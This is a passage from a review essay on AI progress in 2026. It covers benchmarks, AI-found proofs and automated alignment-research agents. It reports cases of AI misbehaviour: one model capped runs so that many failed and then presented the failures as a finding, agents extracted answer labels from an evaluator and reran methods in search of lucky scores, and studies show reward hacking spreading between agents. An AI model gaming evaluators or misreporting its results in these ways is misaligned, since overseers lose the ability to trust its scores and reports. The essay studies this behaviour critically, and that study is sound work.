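A benchmark with a short life can't hold a field's attention for long, but rapid turnover gives more influence to whoever chooses the next one. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark on which the best model scored 12 per cent. The researchers chose areas where they expect AI to earn the most money soonest, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. If developers adopt the benchmark as a target, one research firm's forecast of AI revenue will influence what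 models learn to do.

Combining many benchmarks into one score makes it harder to game any single test, but can hide differences that matter. Epoch AI publishes such an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software, where Fable scored 167, so a programmer who relied on the overall score would pick the weaker model for the job.

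Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with roughly the information a new employee would get. Graders used the standards they apply to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

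In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions. The two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, but on the real tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

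The 17-point gap suggests that the index doesn't measure something that matters at work. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work: benchmarks often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Still, a few tasks from one organisation can't establish which model is better at office work in general, and with so few tasks, one or two bad attempts can change the average a lot.

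Tests like this are also slow because people have to read and grade every result, so they can't supply the thousands of quick scores a research agent needs when trying to raise a metric. And their tasks become too easy as models improve. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

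## Mathematics: ambitious targets with an exact check

Open problems in mathematics avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. A model can't have read the answer during training, because nobody knew it, and a computer can check a formal proof without human graders. Many open problems are also very ambitious targets, and in 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous ones. These results are the strongest evidence in favour of fixed objectives.

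### What AI proved in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives almost 2n pairs, so a 10 by 10 grid has 180. Erdős knew of better arrangements, but he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that for some such ε, there are ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014, according to the newsletter Natural 20. The true maximum is still unknown.

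The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map is reversible nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it, and confirms the counterexample with a separate proof assistant.

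The mathematician Terence Tao writes out the full map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Its Jacobian determinant is always −2, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. For example, the map's third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 0 at all three points. At the second point, the calculation is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The counterexample extends to higher dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

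On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It counted 63 per cent of them as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

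One of the October results was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the two limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

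Alpöge found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

### A check at the end and a score along the way

A proof checker doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came, so the failure doesn't show what to try next. Searching for a proof is like trying to open the combination lock with 40 switches, except that mathematicians know a lot about which approaches are worth trying.

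That knowledge greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, only one choice is right at each step, and the checker can test only the whole proof. The second column gives the average number of attempts a search needs in that case. The third gives the average if it can check each group of five steps separately.

| Chance of choosing each step correctly | Attempts with one check at the end | Attempts with a check every five steps |
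|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind choice among ten) | 10^20 | 400,000 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 128 |
| 80% | 87 | 12 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 |

Extra checks on intermediate results help most when the searcher knows least, but they require knowing which results to aim for. A checker can confirm that an intermediate result is correct without showing whether it helps prove the theorem. Choosing useful results depends on what the model has learned about mathematics and on trying many routes. Jacob Tsimerman, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks AI systems have an edge partly because they can pursue difficult routes for longer than people can.

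A closeness score could have misled the search for the Jacobian counterexample. The determinant of a map like this one could have about 1,300 unwanted terms, all of which must vanish. Tao points out that brute force is very unlikely to find such a map. An obvious score, based on how many unwanted terms remain, would be perfect for the map that leaves every number unchanged. That map has no unwanted terms, but it is reversible, so it can't be a counterexample.

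The unit distance problem has a different difficulty. The guaranteed n^1.014 unit-distance pairs exceed the square grid's 2n only when n passes about 3 × 10^21, so a program that counted unit distances among a few hundred points would have provided little evidence about Erdős's conjecture.

A useful score can guide a search. AlphaEvolve used one to slightly improve the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The later systems solved more famous problems without such a score, but they also used newer models, so comparing them with AlphaEvolve can't show which kind of evaluator is better.

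### What the checker confirms

A proof checker can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. Before certifying the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved this statement and not a similar one, and that the proof was valid. Because Lean might have a bug, they also ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven not to accept invalid proofs.

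Joachim Breitner, who built one of those two, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, much as programs in AgentDiscover's tests had exploited loopholes in their evaluators. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

The October results had weaker guarantees. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

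A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof for this result does not correspond to the written one.

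### Whether the targets were deceptive

AI systems solved many ambitious mathematical problems in one year, which is evidence against the claim that ambitious goals are nearly always out of reach of anyone who aims at them. But the results don't show that the steps towards those goals looked like progress. A checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs gives no intermediate score that could mislead a search. The successes therefore count against giving up the goal, but not against Stanley and Lehman's premise that stepping stones rarely resemble the goal.

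Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof supports that premise. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes starting from a toy problem where two quite different ideas worked together. He then looked for a setting in the real problem where they might combine in the same way, and Claude went far ahead of him near the end. A researcher who ranked results by closeness to the Riemann hypothesis might well have ignored the toy problem. Like the directors of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, Alpöge kept the goal fixed but didn't require each step to look closer to it.

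An earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had a visible measure of progress, the share of zeros proven to lie on the centre line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a member of staff asked Claude to try the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven share from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Even 100 per cent would not prove the hypothesis, because the share is a limit over infinitely many zeros and still allows exceptions. Alpöge's timeline for the successful proof starts with one of OpenAI's October results, not with this one. But the attempt produced a valuable result that nobody had asked for, so an ambitious objective can also lead people to useful things other than its target.

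Experts also had trouble predicting the stepping stones. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that "no one ever imagined" proving the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full one. If a funder had asked specialists to list the missing steps, the weak form would probably not have been on the list.

### Who laid the stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman could also reply that earlier mathematicians had already done the exploring, and there is good evidence for this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the October proof about zeta's zeros needed no new concepts. The proof drew on hidden connections between old ideas and on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. The tools in the unit distance result weren't new either, although their use on that problem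 apparently was. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the full Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

But much of that earlier work had its own objectives. Alpöge says his argument descends from one Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with AI help, that several fluid equations can break down even under smooth outside forces. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been trying to construct such breakdowns. The approach adds small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow, lets the flow amplify them until they dominate, and then repeats the process.

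These stepping stones came from a community whose members pursued many different goals, some of them close to the final one. That fits Stanley and Lehman's advice that a whole community shouldn't share a single objective, but it doesn't show that the people who made the stepping stones were exploring without an objective. Alpöge also says that some of the ideas in the Riemann proof were new and that Claude suggested a step that would astonish other mathematicians.

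A better test would train one model on all of mathematics and another on everything except the papers on one topic, then give both the same problems. If the second model failed only where the missing papers mattered, that would show how much these systems depend on stepping stones that other people found.

### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems, like a list of great inventions, leaves out the failures. OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems. It published results on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent, and full solutions to about 6 per cent. The lack of published results on the other 3,600 or more doesn't show that their objectives were deceptive, because a problem can be hard for other reasons.

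Leech and colleagues report that the release included apparent proofs for 90 of 500 top open problems, or 18 per cent, twice the overall rate. If the solved problems were merely the easiest ones, the success rate should be lower for more important problems, so this figure gives no sign that success was limited to minor questions. However, AI models ranked the problems by importance, and their rankings may not match how hard the problems are.

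Failed attempts matter less when each one is cheap. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If every attempt had cost that much, all 4,000 would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result. The true total could be much higher, because the estimate covers successful attempts and some failures may have run longer. The proof about zeta's zeros also didn't come from the standard procedure.

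The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a lucky selection. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had also put it on a list of seven prize problems in 2000, along with Navier–Stokes, so nobody can have chosen either problem afterwards to make AI's record look good. AI solved the two within three months of each other. But the Riemann proof took months of work with an expert, so it isn't evidence of what a single prompt can do.

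### What a proof leaves out

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Proofs used to be a reasonable proxy for that understanding because people could rarely produce one without it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that AI has weakened this proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law even though the checker still correctly confirms that there is a proof, because a proof no longer shows that anyone understands the theorem.

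People have learned much more from some of the 2026 results than from others. Tao published an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample a day after Alpöge announced it. He explains most of what seems miraculous about it by multiplying polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear ones, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic factor, and these correspond to the three points that the map sends to the same point. Tao still has no fully satisfying explanation for one step.

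Nobody has explained the Riemann proof in this way. Alpöge said that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true."

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede claim that an argument has to give people insight to count as a proof at all. Mathematicians do value insight, but its absence doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Others can now use the Riemann hypothesis as an established fact, so the result can be a stepping stone even before anyone understands it. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite the weaker result.

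Solving a problem can also remove a reason to explore. In September, before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A solution would do little for weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while working on it. If an AI system gives only the answer, mathematicians may lose their reason to develop those methods.

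Targets made of existing problems also leave out the work of choosing new ones. Mathematicians had to define the zeta function and see that its zeros were worth studying before anyone could state the Riemann hypothesis. A checker can confirm that a new definition is consistent with the rest of mathematics, but it may take decades of work to learn whether the definition is useful. OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already posed, so its release is poor evidence about whether the model could find good new questions.

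McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining, reviewing and improving proofs. Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", similar to the credit mathematicians have received for new proofs. Such credit would reward the understanding that proof targets leave out, but people would have to judge whether each explanation was good.

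## Groups of research agents raising a single score

Few research questions have a proof checker, but some have results that a program can score. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine research agents worked together to raise one such score on a problem from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The experiment also recorded how varied the agents' ideas were, so it gives direct evidence on whether a shared target narrows a search.

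### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. Researchers study a small version of this problem with two models. A weak "teacher" model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers look for a way to train a stronger "student" model on those labels so that it outperforms the teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to pick the better of two chat answers.

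The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80 per cent. A method that brings the student to 64.6 per cent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

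Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store of code and an evaluator that returned scores.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher labeled with the most confidence, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, corrected them accordingly, and scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

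The comparison with people is uneven, though. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the two researchers spent 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days. The researchers were also adapting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that agents can make fast progress on this problem, but not that they would beat people who had the same time and freedom.

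### Assigned directions and diversity collapse

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. These agents soon settled on similar ideas, a problem known as diversity collapse. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts their final score at almost three times the human score, which means a little under 0.69.

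To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in a family, and the sum runs over all families in use. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If six of them move to self-training and the other three stay in separate families, it falls to 1.45 bits, less than three equally popular families would give. It is zero when all nine work in one family. The entropy fell quickly without suggestions, as agents crowded into a few families like self-training, but the variety lasted when agents received suggestions.

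This looks like good evidence that narrowing hurt the search, but the suggestions may have helped both by spreading the agents out and by giving them directions a researcher thought worth trying. An experiment could separate these effects by giving all nine agents the whole list of suggestions and letting them choose. Wen and colleagues report only one group of nine for each condition, so luck may also explain some of the difference.

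More detailed guidance didn't help. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of them were again about self-training, and the agents did much worse. A fixed workflow also held them back, because an agent that had to follow every step couldn't first run a small test of a doubtful assumption.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes). The agents had to train small models to do better on several benchmarks at once. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. But across the ten problems, the variety of a group's ideas did not correlate with its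 score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced safety researchers. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to contradict the April result, but the agents were a newer model and began with a shared review of the literature. For problems as well studied as these, the agents may have found a good method straight away from that review, in which case agreeing early did little harm. The agents also changed course on two of the problems, switching to another type of training when it began to score better.

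Requiring the agents to produce novel methods had mixed effects. In two extra runs, a judge model rejected any method that wasn't novel enough. These runs matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other, a difference that a single benchmark score would not have shown.

### Gaming the score and failing to transfer

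The April agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a second task, checking answers to mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also extracted correct labels from the evaluator. An agent could submit its predictions, change one answer, resubmit them, and tell from the change in score which answer was right.

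Other agents retrained the same method with different random numbers, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating entries it detected. But agents could consult the evaluator as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search, and the final score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

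A better test is whether a method works on data the agents didn't use while developing it. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The test therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues also tried only one simple way of getting the larger model to state its preferences, and suspect that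 a better one might have worked.

The follow-up had stronger safeguards. Its agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about an extra benchmark that the researchers held back to check the results. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent's reasoning called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It also helped to develop methods on several benchmarks, because those developed on only one did not work well on others.

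### Groups that write proposals together

Agents may also converge when there is no score to raise. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. They held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics for each type of group, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3, and collected over 10,000 proposals.

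They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. A program rates the similarity of each pair of proposals from 0 to 1 and combines the ratings into this estimate. Two identical proposals count as 1, two unrelated ones as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.9 as about 1.22. When experts compared pairs of collections, they agreed with the score 87 per cent of the time about which was more varied.

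Groups in which every agent played an early-career researcher scored 8.08 for the range of their ideas, while groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65. A judge model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but the early-career groups' proposals were the most workable.

When agents talked as equals, groups playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than groups playing juniors. Chen, Tong and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, rather than to expertise alone. The agents were all one model told to play different roles, so the "experts" knew no more than the "juniors", and the result may not apply to people.

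Larger groups produced only slightly more varied proposals. When groups grew from three agents to seven, the total Vendi score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each group wrote one joint proposal per discussion, and the score compares proposals from different discussions, so it doesn't measure how many ideas each agent had. There is no strong reason to expect that doubling the size of every group would double the differences between their proposals.

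Dense communication among the agents made groups converge sooner. Groups whose members wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's started with the most variety, and splitting a group into smaller ones kept its members criticising each other for longer. This resembles the benefit of sparse networks in Zollman's model, but here nobody checked which group had found the best idea.

### Different models, similar answers

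Mixing models from different companies may help less than expected, because the models may be less different than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

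Random choice is a low standard for this comparison, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in forecasts on 568 questions. It compares this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found among human forecasters. The people and the models answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

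The evidence is weaker for open-ended work. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that the answers formed two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined the original answers and new ones, and instead found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. It also notes that the original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would be expected to differ more. The original standard often counted answers as similar even when their ideas were different. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The critique leaves open whether models are unusually alike in such tasks.

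### Why copies count for less than people

If several agents tend to make the same mistakes, asking more of them adds less information. Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity, every estimate has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of their average is v × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. With independent agents it would be v/n, so the number of independent agents that would give an equally reliable average is:

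effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 agents with a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

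If human forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten forecasters provide as much information as just over five independent ones. At the correlation of 0.77 found in the forecasting test, three models provide as much as about 1.2 independent models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly also adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

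*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied the formula to teams of up to 30 agents. When copies of one model debated hard multiple-choice questions, the team levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.2 agents. Mixing three model families raised the limit to about 1.9. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, 30 debating agents were worth about 1.8, while 30 agents that reviewed only their own earlier answers were worth about 6. However, these figures measure the variety of answers, so they also fall when agents agree because they are right. The debating and self-reviewing teams were about equally accurate.

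The formula describes how reliable an average is, which matters when agents vote on whether a result is true. Searching for a discovery is different, because one success can be enough. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a simple case where all agents copy a single answer with probability r and otherwise work independently. Suppose each agent has a 5 per cent chance of making the discovery and r is 0.3. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 71 per cent. Three independent agents would have a 14 per cent chance. So 100 similar agents may be only as reliable as three independent ones when they judge a result, but they are far more likely than three to make a discovery, provided they don't all copy the same answer every time.

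### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also become more alike during a project by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

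In the main experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A reviewing agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

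Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One agent was set to cheat in every round, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

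These results show that agents imitate what is in a shared record, but the tasks made imitation especially tempting. No code could pass without cheating, so any success in the record was a cheat. Agents may have copied it because its acceptance looked like permission, or because it showed them a method they hadn't thought of. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

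For a group of agents raising one score, the forum or leaderboard serves the same purpose as Vaid's record. It spreads useful discoveries. In a single run of the August follow-up, agents closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score without the forum, compared with 23 per cent with it. But tricks that fool the evaluator also appear on the forum or leaderboard as successes. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings reach the team before then. In one experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been marked as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

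### Whether delegation frees people to explore

Wen and colleagues argue that research agents could widen inquiry even if the agents explore narrowly. Alignment has more promising directions than researchers, so the time people spend on well-specified problems leaves less for "vaguer, riskier bets". If agents take over those problems, people can spend more time on questions that need human judgment.

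Some evidence supports this division of labour. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and agents creating benchmarks together and found that people were still especially important for coming up with ideas. Agents are also cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that running the model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour.

But the argument assumes that people will use the time they save to work on vaguer problems, and none of these experiments measured whether they do. Some of the time will go to supervising agents. In the August study, agents wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods. Reading each paper for an hour would take one person 40 working weeks. People can read only the papers on the highest-scoring methods, but those methods are also the most likely to have benefited from luck or an undetected trick. Wen and colleagues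 expect that designing evaluations agents can't game will become the main bottleneck. That work takes judgment, but it helps with problems that already have a score.

Cheap progress could also attract more effort to measurable problems. If $18,000 buys a large improvement on one within a week, a laboratory that judges its staff by results may become less patient with a vague project that has produced none after a year. Benchmarks gave machine learning researchers a similar incentive.

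*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people can separate the two types of work so neatly. Even a task with a clear score involves judgments about which tests to run and what the results mean. It is also hard to check whether a body of research is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training will make related errors, so many studies by similar agents may look like much stronger evidence than they are. The effective-number formula shows how large that mistake could be, but the paper makes an argument about future research and does not measure how often the mistake happens.

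Anthropic suggests that agents may not need good judgment about which ideas are promising, because they can try so many. That is plausible where an evaluator can score each idea quickly and correctly. Trying many ideas doesn't help with vaguer questions, so the case for delegating to agents depends on what people work on next. A laboratory could find out by giving agents to randomly chosen teams and comparing the problems that people on teams with and without agents took up over the following year.

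## Whether AI narrows what science studies

Research agents are new, but scientists have used other kinds of AI for decades, so published papers may show whether AI changes the range of topics they study. Three large studies from 2026 had mixed results. One found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Another found that research agents propose a narrower range of ideas than people publish. The third found that an AI tool led biologists to pay more attention to neglected proteins.

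### Measuring the ground that papers cover

Counting topics requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Researchers can avoid this with an embedding, in which a language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, so researchers can treat the lists as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions and measure the distances between them. Novelty search uses distances between robots' behaviours in much the same way.

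In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and it identified 310,957 (0.75 per cent) that used AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

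To compare the two groups, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 papers at random from each, found the average position c of each sample, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it. They call this distance the knowledge extent:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i. They repeated the draw 1,000 times in each discipline. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, a reduction found in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus subfields.

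The 4.63 per cent is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that scientists dropped one topic in 20. The measure also depends heavily on a single outlying paper. Suppose five papers lie at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line. Their average is 4 and their extent is 4. Five papers at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have an average of 2 and an extent of 8, so they seem twice as spread out, although four are identical. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated each group's entropy, which is lower when papers are concentrated in a few areas. AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, so outliers can't explain the whole result.

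Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work were less likely to cite each other when that work used AI. They measured this as follow-on engagement, the share of pairs of citing papers in which one cites the other. If ten papers cite one original, they form 45 pairs, and if nine of those pairs contain a citation, the engagement is 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower when the original paper used AI, which in this example would mean about seven linked pairs instead of nine. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which researchers may duplicate work they don't know about. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore came from AI papers clustering together rather than from the work that followed each one.

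### Whether AI caused the narrowing

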